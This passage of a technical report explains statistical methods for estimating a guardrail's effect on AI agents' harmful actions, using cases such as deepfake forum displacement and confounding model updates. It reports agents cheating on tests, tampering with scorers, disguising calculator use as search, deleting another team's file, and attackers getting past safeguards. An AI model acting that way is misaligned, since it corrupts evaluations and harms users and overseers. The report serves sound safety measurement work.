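*The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein, 2018) uses a second model to estimate the error that a poor match causes and correct for it. Suppose the best mix averaged 3.7 before the guardrail, while Team averaged 4.0. If donors that start 1.0 higher also tend to end 0.9 higher, the correction adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the mix's later rate. The correction is equivalent to allowing some negative weights, so it brings back a little of the extrapolation that the original method rules out.

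Synthetic difference-in-differences requires the mix to move in parallel with the treated unit but not to start at the same level, so it could be used for a product that is riskier than every donor. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method also gives more weight to the earlier periods in which the donors looked most like they did after the change. The method then runs difference-in-differences with both sets of weights.

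Stewart and colleagues tested these two methods on simulated data in which the treatment did nothing. With one treated unit and ten or fewer donors, the 95% confidence intervals from synthetic difference-in-differences included the true effect of zero only 85% to 90% of the time. The intervals became reliable with about 25 donors.

The augmented method depended on the number of periods instead. Its p-value can't fall below one divided by the total number of periods, and with fewer than 20 periods its intervals were too wide to detect much. The team's 24 weeks would give a minimum p-value of 1/24, or about 0.042, regardless of the number of donors. But the simulations imitated state wages and surveys of teenagers' soda consumption, which are much smoother than weekly counts of deleted databases. When trends were parallel, plain difference-in-differences was more precise than either method.

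A Bayesian structural time series, the model behind Google's CausalImpact software, forecasts Team's rate from the donors and from Team's own earlier trend and seasonal pattern. It gives a range of plausible values for each week. If the donors predict Team badly, the forecast depends more on Team's own trend and has all the problems of an interrupted time series. The standard version also assumes bell-shaped errors, which fit poorly when weeks have zero, one or two incidents.

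All three methods still need donors that the guardrail did not affect.

### Deepfake forums after a law and a shutdown

Analysts can also look for displaced misuse directly, by using the place it may move to as the treated unit. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) does this for AI-generated sexual images shared without the subject's consent.

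On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after a service provider cut it off. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted the two events as one and studied 4chan and two other sites, which they left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, the treated units were sections likely to contain deepfakes or requests for them, and the donors were the site's other pornographic sections. The data run from November 2024 to September 2025.

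| Site and section | Weekly measure | Average gap from synthetic control | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
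| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The evidence from 4chan is weaker than the size of the increase suggests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the result significant because it reached the lowest possible p-value, but with only nine usable donors that value was 0.100. An incident also took the whole site offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, and some sections may have recovered faster than others.

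On Website A, posts began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law. Another possible cause is Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their illegal content by 16 March. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the analysis to that date, the average gap was similar, at 763 posts a week, and the ratio used in the placebo test rose from 79 to 635. This result supports the finding that posting rose but makes it harder to attribute the rise to the American events. The shutdown of MrDeepfakes cannot explain an increase that started seven weeks earlier, unless users knew about the shutdown in advance.

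Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites. They didn't follow individual users, so their evidence is that activity rose elsewhere at about the right time. The rise is also puzzlingly large. By the count they cite, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier or the sites count posts very differently, most of the increase must have come from people who hadn't been posting on MrDeepfakes.

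Displacement has precedents. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite research finding that after two American laws against sex trafficking passed in 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed and advertising on offshore sites rose within months. Other research they cite found that some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, though the drop doesn't show whether people stopped or moved elsewhere.

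### Were the forums' donors unaffected?

The design assumes that the two events changed posting in the deepfake sections but not in the donor sections. Because the donors come from the same site, an outage or a surge of visitors that affects every section equally doesn't bias the comparison. But the American law covers real intimate images as well as synthetic ones, and the British law applied to all three sites. If either law discouraged people from posting real images in the donor sections, the synthetic control would be too low and the estimated rise in deepfakes would be too large.

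Other errors would make the rise look too small. People who arrived from MrDeepfakes may also have posted in the donor sections, which would raise the synthetic control. On Website B, one post can carry several tags, so the same deepfake may count towards both the treated section and a donor. Users there may also have started to tag the same kind of image differently, which could explain why posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below their synthetic control while "AI-generated" posts rose above theirs.

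Rebuilding each mix without the sections most likely to contain real images shared without consent would show how much the first problem matters. A company could likewise leave out the products its refused users are most likely to try next. Abadie recommends investigating what else happened to a donor if removing it changes the estimate a lot but barely affects the earlier match.

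## How can the guardrail be separated from model updates, new tasks and new users?

Interrupted time series, difference-in-differences and synthetic controls all give wrong estimates of a guardrail's effect when something else changes only for the users who have the guardrail. For a deployed agent, the most likely changes are a new model, new kinds of task and new users. Any of these can change the harm rate as much as a guardrail does.

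### How large a model change can be

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scorer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

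Models from a single developer differ too. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan dates to 12 November 2026, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Gemini 4 Neon, dated six days later, cheated in 8.0%. If those rates carried over to real work, a company that switched from Hydrogen to Neon in the week it added a guardrail that had no effect would see cheating fall by 57%, which is more than even the naive estimate for Team's guardrail.

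Some updates change much less. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. With 475 runs per model, those differences could be chance, so an analyst can't assume either way whether an update mattered.

How well a guardrail works can also depend on the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises with and without instructions not to cheat. The sternest instructions, which listed the banned behaviours and threatened automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but raised it in four models. An estimate made with one model may therefore not hold for its replacement.

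### Unannounced and overlapping updates

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks. It introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It also added a length limit to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session, and released that change on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7.

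| Dates in 2026 | What differed in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and the reasoning bug |
| 7–9 April | The reasoning bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three changes |
| 16–19 April | The length limit, with Opus 4.7 newly available |
| From 20 April | Opus 4.7 without the length limit |

A guardrail study comparing the 12 weeks before 26 March with the 12 weeks after would have averaged over all of these changes. Anthropic reports that the changes reached different parts of its traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

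Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's servers made its models' answers worse. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice, dates a Sonnet 4 bug from 5 August to 4 September and reports that its impact grew from 29 August. In a log, a fault that grows over several days looks like a trend in the agent's behaviour.

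OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 without announcing the change in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, and that it made the model noticeably more eager to please. The rollout began on 24 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" had encountered the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different prompt.

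### Recording what ran

To separate these changes, analysts need to know what was running in each session. The log should record the model's full version identifier, the versions of the agent software, its tools and the guardrail, and settings such as reasoning effort. It should also record a fingerprint of the system prompt, which is a short code that changes whenever the prompt's text does. If the company runs experiments on its users, the log should show which ones applied. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce.

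Release notes are a poor substitute for this record. Anthropic's postmortem dates the change in default effort to 4 March, but bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, gave 3 March in a comment on Hacker News. Users also install updates on different days and override defaults. Release notes can help identify updates that changed only the log. For example, bcherny was replying to a user who had inferred from stored sessions that the agent was thinking less. One recent update had changed only whether the reasoning was saved to those files.

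Version identifiers would not have revealed the 2025 server bugs. Running the same small set of test tasks every day could reveal some similar bugs, but only if the tasks trigger them.

### When the model and the guardrail change together

Suppose that a guardrail halves destructive actions and that a new model, whatever the guardrail does, removes a fifth of them. There are four possible combinations, with these rates per 10,000 sessions:

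| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Guardrail | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If the guardrail arrives in week 13 and the new model in week 15, the log for weeks 13 and 14 shows the old model with the guardrail. Analysts can then compare 2.0 with 4.0 and leave the new model out. However, a plan the size of Team would have only about 20 destructive actions in those two weeks. Some products let users stay on the old model for longer, which gives more data, but those users may be doing different work from the ones who switch.

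If the model update and the guardrail both arrive in week 13, Team's log shows only their combined effect, a fall from 4.0 to 1.6. The model's effect can then be estimated from a plan that got the update without the guardrail. If Enterprise's rate fell by a fifth, from 3.0 to 2.4, the same proportional fall would take Team's rate from 4.0 to 3.2, and the guardrail's rate ratio would be 1.6 / 3.2 = 0.5.

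This comparison works only if both plans got the same update and it affected them equally. bcherny wrote that Anthropic would test a high-effort default for Team and Enterprise users, so two plans may run the same model at different default effort levels. The same bug can also affect one plan more than another. The reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so it would have done more damage on a plan whose users often returned to a session after a long break.

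When the new model and the guardrail reach all users at the same time, no analysis of the logs can separate their effects, because every guarded session also uses the new model. The company can report that the release as a whole coincided with a 60% fall, but it cannot attribute any particular share of that fall to the guardrail.

Only new runs can then fill in the missing combinations. Anthropic did this for the system prompt it released alongside Opus 4.7. Engineers removed lines from the prompt and reran a broad set of tests on both the new model and its predecessor. Performance on one test dropped 3% with both models, so the new model alone could not explain the drop.

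Even with all four rates, the guardrail's share of the fall depends on how analysts calculate it. The guardrail prevents 2.0 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions with the old model but 1.6 with the new one, because the new model attempts fewer. The rate ratio is 0.5 for both models. When the ratio also differs between models, as it did in Kouremetis's tests, the figure for the model the company now runs is the most useful.

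### When the tasks change

An agent's task mix is the share of its sessions that involves each kind of work. Suppose that harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions of file editing and in 10 of every 10,000 sessions of infrastructure work, such as changing servers or databases. If infrastructure makes up 20% of sessions, the overall rate per 10,000 is

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8

If infrastructure work then drops to 10% of sessions, the rate becomes

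(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.9

Overall harm has fallen by 32%, although neither kind of work has become safer. If a guardrail was introduced at the same time, a before-and-after comparison would make the whole 32% drop look like the guardrail's effect.

Direct standardisation removes this distortion. Epidemiologists use it to compare death rates in populations of different ages. Analysts choose one task mix, called the standard, and apply it to the rates from both periods:

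standardised rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

Each s is a kind of task's share in the standard mix, and each r is the harm rate for that kind of task in the period. With the earlier mix as the standard, the example looks like this:

| | Before | After, guardrail has no effect | After, guardrail halves infrastructure harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per 10,000 file-editing sessions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm per 10,000 infrastructure sessions | 10 | 10 | 5 |
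| Infrastructure share of sessions | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall rate | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Standardised rate | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

In the last column, the overall rate has halved, but the standardised rate, which uses the earlier mix of sessions, has fallen by 36%. Using the later mix as the standard would give a fall from 1.9 to 1.4, or 26%. This fall is smaller because the guardrail helps only with infrastructure work, and the later mix has less of it. Both figures are correct: 36% is the reduction the guardrail would have achieved for the sessions the company used to have, and 26% is the reduction it achieves for the sessions the company has now.

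Standardisation accounts for a change in tasks only if the categories capture it. If infrastructure users moved from live databases to test copies, harm within that category would fall, and the standardised estimate would include that fall in the guardrail's effect. Analysts should classify sessions by the user's opening request, because the guardrail can change which commands the agent runs later. Work that was impossible before week 13, perhaps because it needs a new tool, has no earlier harm rate for comparison, so analysts have to leave it out and report how much they excluded.

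### When the guardrail changed the task mix

Standardisation gives the wrong estimate of the effect of availability if the guardrail itself changed the mix of tasks. Suppose infrastructure work fell from 20% to 10% of sessions because the guardrail refused so many commands that users went back to doing it by hand. The 32% fall in the agent's harm rate would then be part of the guardrail's effect, but standardisation would reduce the estimate to zero. The company would also have to count the agent's lost work as a drawback of the guardrail.

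The opposite response is at least as plausible. A guardrail that halves infrastructure harm might persuade users to trust the agent with more infrastructure work. If that work rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, the overall rate becomes (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.6, which is 7% below its starting value. The standardised rate still falls by 36%. A company that published only the standardised figure would correctly report that harm had fallen on average across kinds of task, but would omit that the total harm in a typical 10,000 sessions had hardly changed.

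A comparison group helps to show which part of the shift the guardrail caused. Analysts can treat the task mix as an outcome and run difference-in-differences on it. Suppose that infrastructure work fell from 20% to 10% on Team and from 20% to 15% on Enterprise, which had no guardrail. If Team's share would also have fallen to 15%, its expected rate without the guardrail is

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 10) = 2.35

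Team's actual rate was 1.9, so half of the fall from 2.8 came from a change that affected both plans. The guardrail caused the other half by discouraging infrastructure work. Adjusting for the full shift would have removed this effect from the estimate, which would have been twice as large as the true effect with no adjustment at all.

### When the users change

A change in the mix of users can produce the same illusion. Suppose that agents take 8 destructive actions per 10,000 sessions with newcomers, because they give vague instructions, and 2 with experienced users. After an advertising campaign, newcomers account for a third of sessions and the overall rate is 4.0. Three months later they account for a sixth, and the overall rate has fallen by a quarter, to 3.0, although the rate within each group is unchanged.

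It is better to compare Team and Enterprise customers who joined in the same month than to follow only customers who joined before the guardrail, because customers who joined together have had equally long to learn. Following only the earlier customers keeps newcomers out of the comparison, but those customers gain experience over the following weeks, so harm in their sessions would probably have fallen even without the guardrail.

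Customers who leave need more care, because the guardrail may be the reason they left. If frequent refusals drive away the customers with the riskiest work, the rate of harmful actions among those who remain will fall even if the guardrail never stops one. Dividing the number of harmful actions by the number of original customers, including those who left, avoids this problem, although the logs won't show any damage that departed customers now cause with another company's agent. Restricting the study to customers active in both periods doesn't avoid it, because this selects the ones who put up with the guardrail.

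### When an early effect fades

People and agents adapt to guardrails over time. In Kouremetis's tests, stricter instructions shifted the remaining cheating from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the exercises. Deliberate attackers have more reason to look for another route. Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people to find ways past models' safeguards. It counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, all by 1,179 of the 4,508 participants. If a working method spreads from the few people who find it, a guardrail can become much less effective without any change to the product.

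An average over the whole later period hides changes in the guardrail's effect. Suppose that a guardrail against attacks halves harm in week 13, and that attackers then learn enough to raise the rate ratio by 6% a week. By week 24 the ratio is 0.5 × 1.06¹¹ = 0.95, so the guardrail is preventing only 5% of harm, but its average effect over the 12 weeks is a 30% reduction. A company deciding whether to keep the guardrail needs the week-24 figure. If it stopped measuring after a month, it would greatly overestimate how much harm the guardrail now prevents.

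Growing reliance on the agent can raise the rate of harm, just as adaptation by attackers can. Users who have gone weeks without an accident may give the agent riskier jobs and check it less often. Calculating the rate separately for each kind of task helps to distinguish the two causes. If the rate rises within the same kinds of task, attackers may have found a way round the guardrail, or users may have stopped checking. If it stays constant within each kind while the overall rate rises, users are giving the agent more dangerous work. The company should also record every change to the guardrail's rules, because if engineers patch its gaps, its effect can appear to last even though the original guardrail would have failed.

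### Replaying recorded sessions

Another way to hold tasks and users fixed is to take sessions from before the guardrail and work out what would have happened in them with it on. *AGENT-RISK*, a framework by Zhao and colleagues, checks each session's logged calls in order and stops at the first one the new guardrail would have treated differently. Each session then falls into one of three cases.

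In an "agree" case, the guardrail would have allowed every call, so the logged outcome stands. In a "stop" case, it would have ended the session, so harm before that point still counts and harm after it does not. In a "continue" case, it would have refused a call and let the agent try something else. The log contains no record of what the agent would have done next. Adding the three gives

P(harm) = P(harm, agree) + P(harm before a stop) + P(harm, continue)

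The first two terms come from the log. For the third, analysts can calculate a range by assuming first that the agent does no further harm in any of the "continue" sessions, then that it does harm in all of them. They can also restore a saved copy of the agent's files from just before the refusal and rerun the session from there.

Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches on 7,200 logged shell-command sessions, using the same two retry gates whose live harm rates they had measured. Gate 1 would have refused at least one call in 14% of the sessions and the stricter gate 2 in 41%.

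| Estimate of the harm rate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Log plus reruns of the "continue" sessions | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs with the gate on | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be confident that harm was at most 25% and task success at least 37%. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live runs led to the same decisions. The reruns used 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live.

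These results come from one family of fairly small models. The researchers could also save and restore the agent's files, which is much harder to do with a customer's live database. Longer sessions make the log less informative, because the agent has more chances to be refused. For one gate, the share of sessions in the "agree" case fell from 77% to 57% as the limit on session length rose to 40 steps.

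Replay also has to restore whatever other agents left behind. When Zhao and colleagues had one agent take over another's work, the second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs. It broke them in 17.8% of tests that started in a clean workspace and in about 12% of tests that started from the saved handover.

If the guardrail is already deployed, the company can replay the unguarded sessions from weeks 1 to 12 with the guardrail on. The replay keeps the old model, tasks and users, so an update in week 13 can't affect the estimate. Estimating what would have happened in guarded sessions without the guardrail requires rerunning every session in which it acted, to find out what the blocked calls would have led to.

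Logs are much less useful for predicting the effect of a new model. Zhao and colleagues gave the inputs from 99 logged sessions to the original model and a new one under the same conditions. The original model reproduced all 99 sessions, and the new model reproduced none. A company therefore has to generate new behaviour from the start to evaluate a model update.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

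OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for generating that new behaviour from past conversations. Engineers remove the current model's last response from recent conversations and have the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts how often the replacements contain each kind of misbehaviour, to forecast the rates after release. Once the model is released, the same grader examines real traffic to check the forecast.

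*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across several releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

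Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior no better than assuming it would behave like its predecessor, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where the rate had changed by at least half, with the closer forecast in 8 of those 11 categories. Its largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

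In principle, a company could use such a forecast to separate the effect of a guardrail from that of a model update, by dividing Team's rate ratio of 0.64 by the ratio forecast for the new model. If the forecast were 0.8, the guardrail's ratio would also be 0.8. But an error of 1.5 times in either direction would put both ratios anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, so the guardrail might have nearly halved harm or increased it by a fifth. Simulating both the old and new models should cancel some of the error, because part of it comes from differences between the simulation and the live product.

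Williams and colleagues measured that part by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, and found that it accounted for most of the largest errors. They also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its predecessor's deployment and from its own. With the model and simulation held constant, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. For at least some kinds of misbehaviour, a shift in conversations between two releases a few months apart can therefore change the rate by more than the 36% fall estimated for Team's guardrail.

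For a typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools act on systems that keep changing, and it isn't safe to give an untested model access to the live systems. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses instead. It had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of these resources, and 11.6% of the time without them. Guessing would give about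 50%.

Old chat logs are a poor substitute for such data. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, their errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about tools, than for other kinds. Rare harm is hard to measure even with recent data. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

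### What replay misses

Replayed sessions contain only requests that users made before the guardrail existed, so they can't show how people would adapt to it. Users may assign riskier jobs because the guardrail seems reliable, customers may leave after too many refusals, and attackers may spend a month looking for a way around it. OpenAI's method replaces only one response in each conversation, so it also leaves out how the user would have replied. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for new models, and a guardrail's refusal may change the rest of a conversation much more than a new model's slightly different answer does.

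The agent may also behave differently if it knows about the guardrail. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it gave up on the task in 181 of 400 runs, more often than replay had predicted. Replaying logs from before that change cannot reveal this response, because the agent had not been told about the gate in those sessions.

Replay estimates the guardrail's effect on a fixed set of requests, while live logs also reflect how people responded to the guardrail. If replaying Team's earlier sessions showed a 50% reduction and the estimate from live logs was 36%, users might have offset part of the benefit by taking more risks. Errors in the replay could produce the same gap. A rise in infrastructure work on Team but not on Enterprise would favour the explanation that users took more risks.

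## How certain can an estimate be when weeks are correlated and incidents are few?

In the worked example, dividing Team's rate ratio by Enterprise's gave 0.56, a fall of 44%. Even if Team's rate would have changed by the same percentage as Enterprise's without the guardrail, that figure depends on four counts that vary by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Its width depends on how many incidents there were and whether they happened independently.

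If they did, each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of the logarithm of the ratio is then roughly the sum of one over each count:

1/240 + 1/108 + 1/180 + 1/144 = 0.026

The square root of this, 0.161, is the standard error. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.77, or a fall of between 23% and 59%. The two plans had 2.4 million sessions between them, but the number of sessions doesn't appear in the calculation. The small number of destructive actions on Team after week 12, 108, limits the precision more than anything else.

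This is the narrowest interval an analyst could defend, because most of what happens in real logs makes it wider.

### Why neighbouring weeks are alike

The causes of harm tend to last. A faulty tool may take a fortnight to fix, and a customer moving its databases may be at it for a month. High weeks therefore tend to follow high weeks, a pattern known as autocorrelation. The simplest model is

εₜ = ρεₜ₋₁ + uₜ

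where εₜ is the gap between week t and its expected value, uₜ is new chance variation, and ρ is the correlation between one week and the next. If ρ is 1/3 and one week has 6 more destructive actions than expected, the next will have 2 more on average.

Twelve correlated weeks contain less information than twelve independent ones, because each partly repeats the last. The variance of their total is larger by a factor of

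1 + 2 × [(11/12)ρ + (10/12)ρ² + … + (1/12)ρ¹¹]

When ρ = 1/3, the variance is multiplied by 1.875. The interval for the guardrail's effect widens to between 0.37 and 0.87, so the smallest plausible reduction is 13% instead of 23%.

Only causes that affect the plans differently matter here. A bad model update that raises harm by the same proportion on both plans for three weeks cancels out of the ratio.

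### Sessions from the same account or the same mistake

Sessions can also resemble each other because they come from the same user or account. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, give the factor by which this raises the variance when every group has M observations and any two in a group have correlation ρ:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

Even a tiny correlation can matter. With 100 sessions per account and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1.99. With 1,000 sessions per account, a correlation of 0.001 gives about the same factor. The formula applies when all of an account's sessions are on one side of the comparison. If the same accounts appear before and after the guardrail, their lasting differences cancel, but temporary changes, such as a bad month at one large customer, do not.

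A single mistake can also produce several incidents. Suppose an agent deletes three databases each time it misreads its instructions. Team's 240 destructive actions then come from only 80 independent mistakes, the variance triples, and the interval becomes 0.33 to 0.97. If half of the mistakes destroyed one database and half destroyed five, the average would still be three, but the variance would be 4.3 times as large as with independent deletions, and the interval would be wide enough to include the possibility of no effect. Counting mistakes instead of deletions avoids false precision, but a company also needs to know whether the guardrail reduces the number of databases that each mistake destroys.

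### Placebo laws that looked effective

For years, researchers studying American state laws ignored autocorrelation. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) found 65 papers in six economics journals that were exposed to the problem, of which only five had tried to correct for it.

"How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?" tested how often ignoring correlation between years produces false effects. Using women's wages in the 50 states from 1979 to 1999, it repeatedly picked a year at random and pretended that 25 randomly chosen states had passed a law that year. Because the laws did not exist, about 5% of them should have had a "significant" effect at the usual threshold. Conventional difference-in-differences found one for up to 45%. About 90% of the false effects were between 1% and 3% of wages, which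 a real policy might plausibly cause.

The error arises because a state with unusually high wages one year usually has them the next, and a law normally stays in force, so a slow drift in wages can look like the law's effect. When Bertrand and colleagues made the imaginary laws switch on and off at random instead, the false positive rate fell to 5%. This is another reason to switch a guardrail off and on, if a company will do it often enough.

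The false positive rate rose with the length of the study, from 8% with 5 years of data to 20% with 11 years and 49% with 21 years. Splitting 12 weeks of logs into 84 days creates the same problem, because the added observations mostly repeat each other but are counted as new information.

Bertrand and colleagues then tried several corrections. Estimating ρ and adjusting for it, the obvious correction, still gave false positives 24% of the time. Other methods did better, at least when there were many states. The table shows the share of imaginary laws that had a statistically significant effect under each method.

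| Method | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Block bootstrap | 7% | 13% | 23% | 44% |
| Standard errors clustered by state | 6% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| One average before, one after | 5% | 5% | 5% | 7% |

The block bootstrap redraws whole states at random, with all their years, to see how much the estimate varies. Clustered standard errors allow any pattern of correlation within a state but assume that states are independent. Comparing one average before the change with one after discards the yearly detail. This last method performed best with six states, but it detected a true 2% effect on wages only 16% of the time with 50 states and 7% of the time with ten.

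In an earlier version of their paper, Bertrand and colleagues suggest checking whether the real law's estimate stands out among the estimates for the imaginary laws. This test works with any number of states. It is essentially the placebo test for synthetic controls, and its p-value has the same lower limit when there are few groups.

### When only one plan has the guardrail

All of those tests applied the law to half of the states, but in the worked example only one plan has the guardrail, which is a much harder case. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) simulated a treatment that had no effect and compared the treated units with 100 untreated ones. The standard test found a significant effect 15% of the time with five treated units and 84% of the time with one.

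The usual formula estimates how variable the treated group is from the spread of the units within it. When only one unit is treated, there is no spread, so the formula sets that variability to zero. In the simulation, the true variance was 99 times the estimate. Adding more untreated units doesn't help. Alvarez and colleagues advise against reporting clustered standard errors when there is only one treated unit.

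One way around this is to treat Team's customers as the clusters, since there may be thousands of them. The interval then accounts for one customer having a bad month, but not for anything that affects the whole Team plan, such as a feature that only Team receives. The method requires clusters to be independent, but customers on the same plan share software, defaults and release dates.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding a wild cluster bootstrap to most analyses of this kind. The analyst assumes that the guardrail had no effect, flips the sign of each cluster's unexplained deviation at random, re-estimates the effect, and repeats this many times to see how large an effect chance can produce. The bootstrap too can fail when very few clusters have the guardrail.

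Otherwise, analysts must estimate Team's variability from other data. They can use other plans if those vary as much as Team does, which is doubtful for plans of different sizes. They can use Team's earlier weeks if the plan was as variable then as it is now, but that takes a long record. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) proposes a test that weakens the assumption about other groups without removing it. Unlike wages, incident counts have a known minimum variance, because a count of 108 independent incidents has a variance of about 108 whatever the other plans do.

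### Corrections for a single series

An interrupted time series relies on Team's own earlier weeks, and analysts have several ways to correct it for autocorrelation.

The Newey–West method keeps the ordinary fitted line and changes only the standard error. It adjusts the standard error based on how similar the residuals, the differences between the data and the line, are a few weeks apart. With 24 weeks of data, a common rule compares residuals one and two weeks apart and gives these comparisons weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

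Prais–Winsten estimates ρ from the residuals, then subtracts ρ times last week's value from this week's, which removes the correlation if the simple model above is right. It then refits the line to the adjusted data and repeats the process until the estimate of ρ barely changes.

In a short series, the fitted line partly follows any slow drift in the data, so the residuals look less correlated than the true errors and the estimate of ρ tends to be too low. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) reduces this bias by estimating ρ only from variation that no fitted line could explain. Analysts can also apply the Satterthwaite adjustment, which widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the standard error.

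Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, tested these methods on simulated series of 6 to 100 points. All the methods estimated the effect correctly on average, but most gave intervals that were too narrow. Ordinary regression with no correction worked best for series of about 12 points or fewer, because there was too little data to estimate ρ. For longer series they recommend REML, with a minimum of 24 points, which Team's 24 weeks just meet.

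Turner and colleagues advise against the common practice of correcting for autocorrelation only if a Durbin–Watson test detects it. With 48 data points and a true autocorrelation of 0.2, the test detected it 7% of the time. With 24 points, the test detected even an autocorrelation of 0.8 only 26% of the time.

The choice of method can decide the conclusion. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a hospital study of cleaning rooms with bleach, with 10 months of data before the change and 24 after. Every method estimated an immediate fall of about 0.4 infections per 1,000 patient-days, but the p-values ranged from 0.002 with Newey–West to 0.095 with REML and the Satterthwaite adjustment. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from 155 months of data on childhood pneumonia in Kenya, where vaccination began in 2011.

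| Method | Estimated fall in pneumonia | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
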